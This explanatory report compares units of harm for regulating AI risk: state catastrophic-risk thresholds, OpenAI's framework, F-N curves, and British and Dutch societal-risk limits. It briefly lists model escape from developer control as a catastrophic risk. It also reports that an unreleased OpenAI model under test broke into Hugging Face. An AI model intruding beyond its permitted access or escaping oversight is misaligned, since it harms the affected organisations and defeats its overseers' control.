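# Societal-risk curves, disability-adjusted life years and insurance loss measures as units for AI harm

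## Why does AI risk need a unit of harm, and which units are used now?

Risk, as regulators and engineers use the word, combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines it this way, and so, in substance, do the authorities that license chemical plants and the actuaries who price flood insurance. Likelihood can be stated as a probability between 0 and 1, but severity has no scale of its own. Anyone who wants to state how severe a harm is must first choose a harm unit to count, such as a death, a lost year of healthy life or a dollar.

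Choosing a unit is harder for artificial intelligence than for a dam or a refinery, because the harms feared from AI differ more in kind. A capable model might help someone make a pathogen, or it might carry out a cyberattack that empties bank accounts and injures nobody. Suppose one system carries a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that kills 200 people, and another carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that destroys $50 billion. On average, that is two deaths a year from the accident and $50 million a year from the attack. The accident is the larger risk only if a death is valued at more than $25 million.

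Commensuration means expressing different kinds of harm in one unit so that people can compare or add them. Ranking risks requires some form of it, even if only an official's unstated hunch. Setting limits raises the same difficulty. A regulator who caps deaths and financial losses separately will approve a system just under both caps and reject one that is slightly over a single cap but otherwise harmless, even if the first would do more harm overall.

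### What the current rules count

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), so the American numbers come from the states. They cover "frontier models", meaning very large general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 ...", or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property arising from a single ...", as the second clause is quoted in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Serious injuries therefore count alongside deaths, the total must exceed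 fifty, and only property counts towards the billion, so the usual shorthand of fifty deaths or a billion dollars is slightly off.

The incident must also be of a listed type. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the list includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from its developer's control.

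New York copied California's figures. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). She signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended definition sets the threshold at "more than fifty people or more than one billion dollars" and, like California's, refers to property and a single incident (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

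Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. Anthropic kept the same figures in a draft federal bill it has shared with members of Congress. The bill would let the government ask a judge to halt a model over a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

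Agreement among these four texts is weak evidence that fifty is the right number, because three of them took it from California. An earlier draft of California's SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people.

The European Union uses no number. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text from July 2025. The Code uses the Act's concept of "systemic risk", which covers serious negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It singles out four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lets each developer define the levels of risk it will accept. The EU's list of harms is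 the widest in any of the rules, but it is also the hardest to turn into a unit, because there is no agreed way to count damage to a fundamental right.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets a far higher threshold than the American states. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which it decides what safeguards a model needs, concerns "severe harm", which a footnote defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" begins at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at 200 billion, the threshold for people is 40 times California's and the threshold for money is 200 times California's. The December 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same sum of money but referred to "many individuals" instead of thousands of people.

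The current version dates from 15 April 2025 and may not last. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no replacement appears among the posts of 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) presented a companion text for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as an account of how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. Its definition of systemic risk includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which combines California's "foreseeable and material" with OpenAI's own term, "severe harm".

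### What the definitions leave open

Under the state laws, each person who dies or is seriously injured adds one to the count, so an incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths meets the threshold, while one with 50 deaths and no injuries does not. OpenAI's "death or grave injury" also treats the two alike. The drafters may have wanted only a rough marker for "very bad", in which case this hardly matters, but it matters a good deal when anyone uses the number to compare risks.

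California's text refers to "people" without qualification, so by its plain words a victim in Lagos counts the same as one in Los Angeles, and a patient with weeks to live counts the same as a newborn. Some deaths are still excluded for reasons unrelated to the victims. Goodwin lists exclusions for risks from information that is already public, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if the outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could have brought it about with the tools of about 2021, and only if the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. A technology that shortened many lives a little, over decades, would have trouble meeting that last condition.

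The dollar measures also differ. OpenAI counts economic damage and the states count damage to property, while the earlier California draft counted "damage to rights in money or property". A long outage of a payment network could cause billions of dollars of harm by OpenAI's measure and almost none by California's. Economists also disagree about which losses a disaster's total should include.

If the drafters meant both thresholds in each pair to mark equally bad events, each pair implies an exchange rate between casualties and dollars. California's is about $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. In the draft with 100 people it was about $10 million, so the amendment that halved the number of people doubled the implied value of a casualty, probably unintentionally. OpenAI's wording is loose enough to fit any rate from roughly $22 million to $450 million. But the texts never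 use these rates to combine the two kinds of harm. Each joins its thresholds with "or", so an incident with 45 deaths and $950 million in property damage falls outside the state definitions, despite nearly meeting both thresholds.

Likelihood gets the least attention in these definitions. Courts know how to argue about "foreseeable" and "material", but neither word corresponds to a probability. A 1-in-100 yearly chance of an incident with 60 deaths has an expected toll of 0.6 deaths a year, while a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of one with a million deaths has an expected toll of 100. Both incidents are over the severity line, and above that line the definitions don't distinguish 60 deaths from a million. It is also unclear whether 1 in 10,000 is "material". OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its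 Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a likelihood and a severity, such as no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an incident that kills over 1,000 people. Some researchers have proposed limits of this form for AI developers. The state definitions instead give a severity without a probability, and they determine what a developer's safety plan must cover. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, for example, describes that plan as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

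The main constraint on AI companies in practice is the capability threshold, a limit defined by what a model can do. OpenAI, for example, starts from its definition of severe harm and builds a threat model, a causal story of how AI could bring that harm about. Its staff then identify the ability that would make the harm possible and design tests for it. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release. The "Critical" threshold covers abilities that open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards even during development.

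OpenAI starts from deaths and dollars, but its Critical thresholds mostly don't use them. In biology, it does link the threshold to a death toll, writing that a novel agent of the worst class could cause "millions of deaths". For cyberattacks, it refers to "catastrophe" and gives no number. For AI that improves AI, it measures speed. One sign of Critical is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

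The argument for capability thresholds is that capabilities can be tested. A laboratory can find out in days whether a model discovers unknown software flaws, but nobody can run an experiment to measure the yearly probability of a disaster. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the new model Astra was the company's first to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

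The announcement was precise about the ability, but estimating how much harm it makes likely also requires assumptions about who gets access, how well the defenders do and what the attackers want. Every capability threshold depends on a judgement about these things, and without a unit of harm outsiders cannot check whether Critical in biology and Critical in cybersecurity are equally strict. The burden of precaution, by contrast, does have a unit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing its most capable training runs need. (The breach was an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an unreleased OpenAI model under test.) Whether 20% is reasonable or excessive depends on how much harm the monitoring prevents, for which there is no comparable figure.

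Limits on capability still have support. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

### Three borrowed tools and four tests

Other fields have worked on severity for longer. Regulators of hazardous industries use the F-N curve, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people against N. Health economists use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which adds years of life lost through early death to years lived in poor health. Insurers use catastrophe models, whose main product is the loss exceedance curve, which gives the yearly probability that losses will exceed a given sum.

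None of these tools was made for AI. Using one for AI requires knowing what it counts, how it adds up different kinds of harm, what data it needs, and who has the authority to set its values. An F-N curve, for example, counts deaths, so it leaves out a cyberattack that kills nobody, however expensive the attack is.

Adding different kinds of harm together always requires weights. California's count of casualties weights a serious injury the same as a death, which is a value judgement even though it looks like simple counting. If a tool states its weights openly, people can at least argue about them, though there may be no suitable weight for some harms.

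The biggest problem in drawing a societal-risk curve for AI is the lack of data. Baker Botts observe that, according to incident reports recently disclosed by leading laboratories, AI has not yet caused damages over $1 billion or widespread deaths. Researchers therefore cannot estimate the frequency of such events from past cases, as they might for dam failures or hurricanes, and will have to rely on models, expert estimates or analogies.

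It is easy to overlook who has the authority to set these thresholds. California's legislators chose 100 people and then 50. New York's legislators adopted California's figure and gave rulemaking power to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers. At OpenAI, company leadership approves or rejects the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. Congress may yet intervene. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a plan by Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the pending FRONTIER Act, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would give way. Somebody would then have to decide whether a law with thresholds of 100 people and $500 million is more protective than one with thresholds of 50 people and $1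 billion.

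## How is an F-N curve built and read?

To draw an F-N curve, an analyst lists the accidents that could happen and estimates how often each would occur and how many people it would kill. For common accidents, the analyst can use records. *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, a study for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, includes curves based on actual rail, road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001. Rare accidents leave few records or none, so engineers have to model them. Jonkman (2007), in a thesis on loss of life in floods, describes two diagrams they use. A fault tree traces a failure back to its possible causes, and an event tree traces it forward to its possible outcomes.

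### Five accidents at one plant

Take an invented chemical plant with five possible fatal accidents. The table lists them from the deadliest down.

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | Running total, F | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank bursts, wind towards the town | 400 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.004 |
| Tank bursts, wind towards the fields | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.005 |
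| Pipeline explodes | 10 | 0.001 | 0.00111 | 0.010 |
| Fire in the loading bay | 3 | 0.004 | 0.00511 | 0.012 |
| Small gas leak | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02511 | 0.020 |

The fourth column gives the F-N curve. The analyst starts with the frequency of the deadliest accident and adds the frequency of the next deadliest at each row, so every entry shows how often an accident kills that many people or more. At this plant an accident kills ten or more people about once in 900 years.

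The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths and the vertical axis shows F. The curve descends in steps. F stays at 0.00111 from 4 to 10 deaths, because no accident on the list kills between four and nine people, and falls to 0.00011 at 11. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and the distance from 1 death to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. On ordinary axes, the part of the curve for the two tank accidents would lie almost flat along the bottom of the graph.

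People often find this cumulative form confusing, according to *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a 2015 report by Spouge and Skjong for the European Maritime Safety Agency. The usual mistake is to read F(10) as the frequency of accidents that kill exactly ten people. That frequency is the drop in the curve just after 10, which here is 0.001.

TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter in an online engineering textbook, defines the curve as the probability of more than n deaths, while most regulators use n or more. The two definitions give different values only at the steps, but the difference there can be large. For this plant, the value at ten deaths is 0.00111 using "n or more" and 0.00011 using "more than n".

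### Why the curve is cumulative

On a simpler graph that showed each accident as a dot at its own frequency, the height of a dot would depend on how finely the analyst divided up the accidents. Suppose a second analyst replaces the pipeline explosion with ten versions of it, one for each section of pipe, each a tenth as frequent and each killing ten people. One dot at 0.001 becomes ten dots at 0.0001, so the explosion looks ten times less likely even though the plant is as dangerous as before. The running total at ten deaths is still 0.00111.

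A regulator who judged the dots one by one could therefore approve almost any plant if the analyst split the list into enough separate entries. Risk matrices, the coloured grids of likelihood against severity that many companies use, share this weakness. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* notes that they generally ignore the cumulative effect of several possible events.

### Finding the expected deaths

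The curve also gives the average number of deaths a year, which engineers often call potential loss of life. One way to calculate it is to multiply each accident's frequency by its deaths and add up the results. The products in the last column of the table add up to 0.051 deaths a year, or about one death every twenty years.

The other way is to add up F(n) for every whole number n from 1 to 400. F is 0.02511 for the first number, 0.00511 for the next two, 0.00111 for the next seven, 0.00011 for the next forty and 0.00001 for the remaining 350. The sum is again 0.051. This works for any list because an accident that kills 50 people is counted in F(1) through F(50), so the sum includes its frequency fifty times, once for each person it kills.

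Expected fatalities are thus the area under the curve when both axes are linear. On logarithmic axes, that area is hard to judge by eye, as London Reconnections' *Transport vs other catastrophic risks* points out. The stretch of the plant's curve between 50 and 400 deaths takes up a third of the graph's width but accounts for only 7% of expected fatalities.

### The criterion line

A criterion line is a limit that the curve should stay below at every number of deaths:

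F(n) ≤ C/n^α

C is the height of the line at one death, the highest frequency the regulator will tolerate for accidents that kill at least one person. The exponent α sets how fast the permitted frequency falls as the death toll rises. On logarithmic axes the line is straight and α is its steepness. If α is 1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer; if α is 2, a hundred times rarer. A British advisory committee chose 1 for the transport of dangerous goods, and the Dutch authorities chose 2 for chemical plants. A line may also stop at some chosen death toll or frequency.

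The choice of α can decide whether a plant passes. With C = 0.03 and α = 1, the invented plant is under the line everywhere. At 400 deaths, the limit is 0.000075 and the curve is at 0.00001. With the same C and α = 2, the plant passes at one death but fails at 3, 10, 50 and 400. To pass at 400, it would need its worst accident to happen less than once in five million years.

The two slopes also spread the permitted deaths differently across accident sizes. If a curve runs exactly along a line with α = 1, every tenfold band, such as accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people or between 100 and 1,000, contributes C × ln 10, or about 2.3C, expected deaths a year. With α = 2, the band from 10 to 100 contributes about 0.18C and the band from 100 to 1,000 about 0.018C, so large accidents add little to the total.

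A line with α = 2 therefore caps expected deaths at about 1.64C a year, however large the worst accident. For C = 0.03 the cap is 0.049, slightly less than the plant's 0.051, so the plant's curve had to exceed the line somewhere. With α = 1 there is no cap, because the total is roughly C × (0.577 + ln N), where N is the largest possible death toll, and this grows slowly with N.

Spouge and Skjong use that formula in reverse to choose C for passenger ships. They begin with airlines, which had about 0.73 deaths per billion dollars of passenger revenue in 2012. A ferry with 1,000 passengers earns about $50 million a year from tickets, so the airlines' rate would allow it about 0.037 deaths a year. Dividing by 0.577 + ln 1,000 gives a C of about 0.005. They call the risk intolerable above a line ten times higher than this one and negligible below a line ten times lower.

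In the limits for ships, the constant C grows with the number of passengers. A single limit line for all ships would be too strict for large ones and too lenient for small ones, and owners might replace one large ship with several small ones, which could raise the total risk. Every F-N curve describes a particular system, such as a ship, a fleet or a country's whole chemical industry, and a limit meant for one makes little sense for another.

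Engineers call α = 1 "risk-neutral" because an activity with only one possible accident has the same expected deaths wherever it sits on the line. If C is 0.03, one death at a frequency of 0.03 a year and 100 deaths at a frequency of 0.0003 a year both average 0.03 deaths a year. The label is misleading for activities with several possible accidents. *F-N Criterion lines*, by the engineering consultant Høj, compares two curves that only just pass a line with C = 0.01. A single-accident curve that touches the line gives 0.01 expected deaths a year, while a staircase that touches it at every whole number of deaths gives 0.075.

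A criterion line can even fail a plant that averages fewer deaths than one it passes. Suppose a second invented plant has only one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 0.0004 a year. It averages 0.04 deaths a year, fewer than the first plant's 0.051, yet it fails the line with C = 0.03 and α = 1 while the first plant passes. Someone who thinks large accidents are worse than their death tolls suggest may accept this result, but it is odd for a limit described as neutral. Høj concludes that criterion lines cannot be recommended for evaluating risk, and cites a 1997 paper in which Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander called judgements based on such lines inconsistent.

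The objection is strongest when the line is the only test. It is weaker against the use that Spouge and Skjong recommend, where analysts use a curve above the line to decide which accidents to examine first for affordable safety measures, and do not reject the ship on that basis alone.

### Societal risk and individual risk

An F-N curve shows societal risk, the risk that a single event kills many people. Individual risk is the yearly probability that one particular person dies from a hazard. TU Delft calculates it by multiplying the probability of an accident by the probability that the person dies if it happens. One hazard can have a higher societal risk than another but a lower individual risk.

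A hypothetical ferry carries a million different passengers a year, once each, and has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a sinking that kills 500 of them. The average toll is half a death a year, so each passenger's risk is 1 in 2 million, which is tiny by most standards. But F(500) is 0.001, ten times what Spouge and Skjong's upper line allows for a ship with 1,000 passengers. They observe that transport tends to combine low individual risk with high societal risk because it spreads its risks over a constantly changing population.

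Mountain climbing is the reverse case. TU Delft puts a climber's risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, 20,000 times the ferry passenger's. But climbers mostly die one or two at a time, so a club with 100 such climbers would expect one death a year and have almost no chance of losing 50 in one event.

Societal risk grows with the number of people exposed, even if each person's risk stays the same. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing someone through a technical fault. If 1,000 people own one, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, and if 10 million do, it is 100. If each of those 100 deaths happened in a separate accident, the F-N curve would be at 100 a year for one or more deaths and at zero for two or more.

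Regulators often set limits on both kinds of risk because neither limit is enough alone. Dutch regulators calculate individual risk near chemical plants for a hypothetical unprotected person who never leaves the spot. The risk then depends only on location, so they can map it as contours around the plant. A worker who spends a quarter of the year's hours there bears about a quarter of the mapped risk.

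### What the graph leaves out

The most obvious omission from an F-N curve is injury. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so an accident that maims hundreds of people but kills nobody cannot be plotted. Jonkman defends the count of deaths as a rough proxy for an accident's severity, because accidents that kill many people usually do other damage too, but he warns that the ratio of deaths to other harms varies. By TU Delft's figures, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed an estimated 3,000 people and severely injured over 200,000. The European rail industry counts a serious injury as a tenth of a death. By that weighting, the injuries at Bhopal would amount to over 20,000 deaths, but an F-N curve would count only the 3,000 people killed.

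An F-N curve also leaves out the victims' ages, as do the casualty counts in the state laws. The point at 400 deaths would be in the same place whether the victims were workers whom the plant pays or neighbours who get nothing from it. Later deaths are easy to miss, since a cancer death twenty years after the tank burst is counted only if the analyst adds it to the toll. Jonkman's method focuses on deaths that follow directly from a single accident, and it excludes deliberate acts such as terrorism.

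A single line also does not show how uncertain its position is. The far right of the curve, which matters most for catastrophes, usually rests on models because nobody has seen accidents that large. Jonkman cites the American space shuttle, for which estimates of the failure rate in the 1980s ranged from 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000. When he wrote, two shuttles had been lost in 113 flights.

If the worst accident at the invented plant were ten times more frequent than the analyst estimated, expected deaths would rise from 0.051 to 0.087 a year. The curve would also cross the line with C = 0.03 and α = 1, so the plant's approval depends on a frequency estimate that no one can check against experience.

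Jonkman describes two ways to handle this uncertainty. An analyst can draw several curves, such as the 5th percentile, the average and the 95th percentile, but readers tend to treat the middle curve as the real one. The analyst can also fold the uncertainty into a single curve by averaging, which usually raises the curve. If the frequency of the worst accident is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.00001 or 0.000001, the average is 0.000037, nearly four times the middle estimate. Better measurements can then lower the curve even if the plant has not changed.

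## Which limits did British and Dutch regulators set, and did they keep them?

Britain and the Netherlands both set limits on how often one industrial accident may kill many people, but neither made its limit legally binding. At 50 deaths, the British limit allowed accidents 500 times as often as the Dutch one. Britain later had a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risk, and Dutch law stopped prescribing the F-N curve on 1 January 2024.

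### Canvey Island and the number for 50 deaths

The British limit comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people live around a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used the case to work out how much risk of a major accident British society would tolerate. An advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods.

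HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the regulator reaches its decisions, classes an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a "single major industrial activity", which can be all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. The limit therefore applies separately to two companies on neighbouring plots, and people living between them could face twice the limit for one site.

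Canvey gave the number some political authority, since elected ministers had made a decision about a real place. But it was a single decision about existing plants, where a refusal would have meant closing or rebuilding them. We can infer little from it about how much risk the same ministers would have accepted from a proposed plant.

HSE called its criteria "merely guidelines", to be read with common sense, and noted that some of those for multiple deaths were under review. It also warned that they apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI system has even less in common with a refinery than a dam does, so the warning matters to anyone who wants to apply the criteria to AI.

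HSE explained that better criteria were hard to find because there were no generally agreed weights for adding up or comparing risks of this kind. A regulator may need weights for the death of a child against that of an elderly person, for death from a dreaded cause such as cancer, and for the fear of irreversible harm to future generations.

### The three regions and the duty to do more

The criterion for 50 deaths is one boundary in a larger scheme, which HSE first published in 1988 for nuclear power stations. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and HSE rules out the activity unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons for the activity to continue. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and HSE usually requires no further reduction unless a reasonably practicable improvement is available.

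The tolerable region lies between them. HSE distinguishes a "tolerable" risk from an "acceptable" one. In its usage, people put up with a tolerable risk to get what the activity provides, such as jobs or electricity, and they expect someone to control it properly.

The scheme also has boundaries for one person's yearly risk of death. The upper boundary is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and the lower one is 1 in a million for both. HSE admitted that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers.

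Most of the pressure on operators comes from a further duty to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even at plants well inside the limits. HSE explained this duty in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations), which it wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn. The operator has to say what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it has not done it.

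An operator may refuse a safety measure because of its cost only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's guidance valued preventing one expected death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that, where the risk is highest, the cost could reach ten times the benefit before an operator may refuse. At the bottom of the tolerable region the multiple would be closer to one, and HSE was unsure how it should rise between those two points.

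Suppose a new valve would cut expected deaths at a plant by 0.01 a year for 20 years. It would prevent 0.2 deaths, a benefit of £330,000 without discounting. If the operator had to spend up to ten times the benefit, it would have to install the valve at any price up to £3.3 million. If the multiple were one, it could decline to install a valve that cost £400,000.

HSE also considered factors other than the numbers. In the late 1990s, gas use killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks and endangering their tenants, often young people.

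### How inspectors came to use expected deaths

The 2001 document sets a limit at only one point, a frequency of 0.0002 for 50 deaths, and refers readers elsewhere for ways to extend it. The COMAH guidance assumed that this point lies on a line with α = 1, which gives C = 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01. The British line is therefore F(n) ≤ 0.01/n.

HSE had two quick tools for rating a site, and both calculated two figures. One was expected fatalities. The other was a "risk integral", which gave large accidents extra weight by formula. The guidance told inspectors to rely on expected fatalities, because recent research had questioned the use of explicit aversion to large accidents. (Whether such accidents deserve extra weight is a dispute of its own.)

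The guidance therefore had to convert the criterion for 50 deaths into a number of expected deaths, and it arrived at 75,000. The figure makes sense as deaths per million years, or 0.075 a year. A curve that follows 0.01/n up to a worst accident of 1,000 deaths gives the same result, since 0.01 × (0.577 + ln 1,000) is 0.075. The guidance set the lower boundary, below which a risk is broadly acceptable, at 520, which fits a line a hundred times lower with a worst accident of 100 deaths.

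Changing the measure can reverse which of the two invented plants in the previous section is judged worse. Under the 2001 criterion, the plant with a single possible accident is intolerable, because it would kill 100 people once in 2,500 years, while the plant with five possible accidents is not. By expected deaths, both plants are under the boundary and the single-accident plant is safer.

The guidance also described societal risk as "uncomfortably high" where HSE had used "intolerable" in 2001. The policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. HSE hoped operators would adopt cheap measures voluntarily and make larger improvements when old plant needed replacing.

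HSE consulted on new policies for societal risk around major hazard sites and appointed a group of academic, industry and government specialists to advise on the responses. HSE's *Societal Risk*, a briefing for that group, covers technical problems to solve before regulators could explicitly consider societal risk in plant regulation and land-use planning. According to the withdrawn guidance, the only societal-risk criterion Britain had adopted was the one for 50 deaths.

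### The Dutch line for filling stations

According to *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a thesis on Dutch safety policy, the Dutch limit F(n) ≤ 10^-3/n² was initially meant for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas. The authorities later applied it to every site under the Seveso directives, the European rules on major industrial accidents, so a roadside filling station and a large chemical works had to meet similar limits.

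Jongejan argues against a single societal-risk limit for everything. In his view, these limits concern efficiency, meaning how much safety society gets for its money, and equity is a separate matter. If reducing risk further costs far more at one kind of site than at another, the two should have different limits. He acknowledges that his conclusions rest on a utilitarian ethic, in which only outcomes count. Residents who believe every town is owed the same protection from disaster have no reason to accept that premise.

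The Dutch line was also less strict in law than it looks on a graph. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing by a national network of safety specialists, explains that the limit on individual risk was legally binding, and no house could stand where that risk was above 1 in a million a year. Societal risk, which the Dutch call "group risk", had only an "orientation value", and municipalities could approve a plan above the line if they could justify the decision.

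A second orientation value covered the transport of dangerous goods by road, rail and water. It was 10^-2/n², ten times the line for plants, but it applied to each kilometre of a route.

### A factor of 500 on paper

The table compares the British line, extended from 50 deaths with α = 1, with the Dutch line for plants.

| Deaths | British limit per year, 0.01/n | Dutch orientation value per year, 0.001/n² | British limit looser by |
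|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 times |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 times |

For accidents that kill N or more people, the British limit is 10N times the Dutch value. The factor of 10 comes from the constant C, which is ten times larger in Britain, and the factor of N comes from the steeper Dutch slope. A Dutch plant on its line could average at most about 0.0016 deaths a year, while a British plant on its line could average 0.075 if its worst accident killed 1,000 people. At 50 deaths, the invented plant with five accidents meets the British limit, but its frequency is 275 times the Dutch value.

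For transport, the British limit can be stricter than the Dutch one. Britain treats a railway line that carries dangerous goods as a single activity, so the limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths is 1 in 5,000 a year for the whole line. The Dutch limit is 1 in 250,000 a year for each kilometre. A 100-kilometre route at the Dutch limit throughout would have such an accident once in 2,500 years on average, twice as often as the British limit permits. For accidents with 1,000 or more deaths on the same route, the British limit is again looser, by a factor of ten.

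Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared how Britain and the Netherlands regulate major accident hazards. He warned that the same number can mean different things in the two countries because their rules have different historical, legal and political contexts. For example, an individual risk of death of 1 in a million per year is the lower boundary in Britain, below which the regulator usually stops asking for improvements, but it is the upper limit for houses near a plant in the Netherlands.

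The societal limits differ in a similar way. Nobody was supposed to exceed the British limit, and an operator below it still has a legal duty to reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A Dutch municipality could approve a plant above the limit if it gave its reasons, so the Dutch limit was closer to a target.

Ale was surprised that land use and risk levels in the two countries still ended up very similar. The rules suggest two explanations. The first is that the duty pushed British risks down from a loose limit, while the discretion let Dutch risks rise above a strict one.

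The second explanation is that the two countries' numbers for housing are much closer. HSE advises against significant new housing near a plant if the yearly risk of death there is above 10 in a million, and it does not object on safety grounds below 1 in a million. Between those levels, it looks more closely at how many people would live there and how vulnerable they are. HSE can be stricter here than with existing plants because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little. Planners in both countries were thus keeping new homes out of broadly similar zones, even though their F-N lines differed at 50 deaths.

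### Attention areas since 2024

The Dutch system that Ale compared changed on 1 January 2024, when the Environment and Planning Act took effect. The Act kept the limit of 1 in a million for individual risk. It has no standard value for group risk, but authorities must still take group risk into account, as the law firm Stibbe's *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act* explains. They do this mainly through "attention areas", zones around a hazardous activity where people indoors may not have enough protection in an accident.

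There are three types, each with its own physical boundary:

- A fire attention area ends where the heat from burning liquid or a jet of burning gas falls to 10 kilowatts per square metre.
- An explosion attention area ends where the pressure wave falls to 10 kilopascals, or where the heat from an exploding tank of pressurised gas falls to 35 kilowatts per square metre.
- A toxic-cloud attention area covers the places where people inside a building could die from the gas, up to 1.5 kilometres away when the decision concerns new buildings.

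For some common activities, the law simply lists a distance. Stibbe gives the example of a gas tank of up to 50 cubic metres with limited yearly throughput, whose explosion area extends 160 metres from the tank and its filling point.

A municipality that allows homes inside an attention area must ensure there are measures to protect the people in them. It can also require stronger construction, such as better fire resistance. Stronger construction is compulsory for new schools, hospitals and nursing homes in fire and explosion areas.

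According to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, an evaluation of the old approach concluded that the F-N curve did not match how administrators and citizens think about risk. Safety also entered the planning process too late, as a check on plans that were already well advanced.

Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026), a draft decree with an explanatory note, adds that some precautions that can save lives did not change the calculated group risk. Examples are orienting a building so that its escape routes lead away from the hazard and providing a good access road for the fire brigade.

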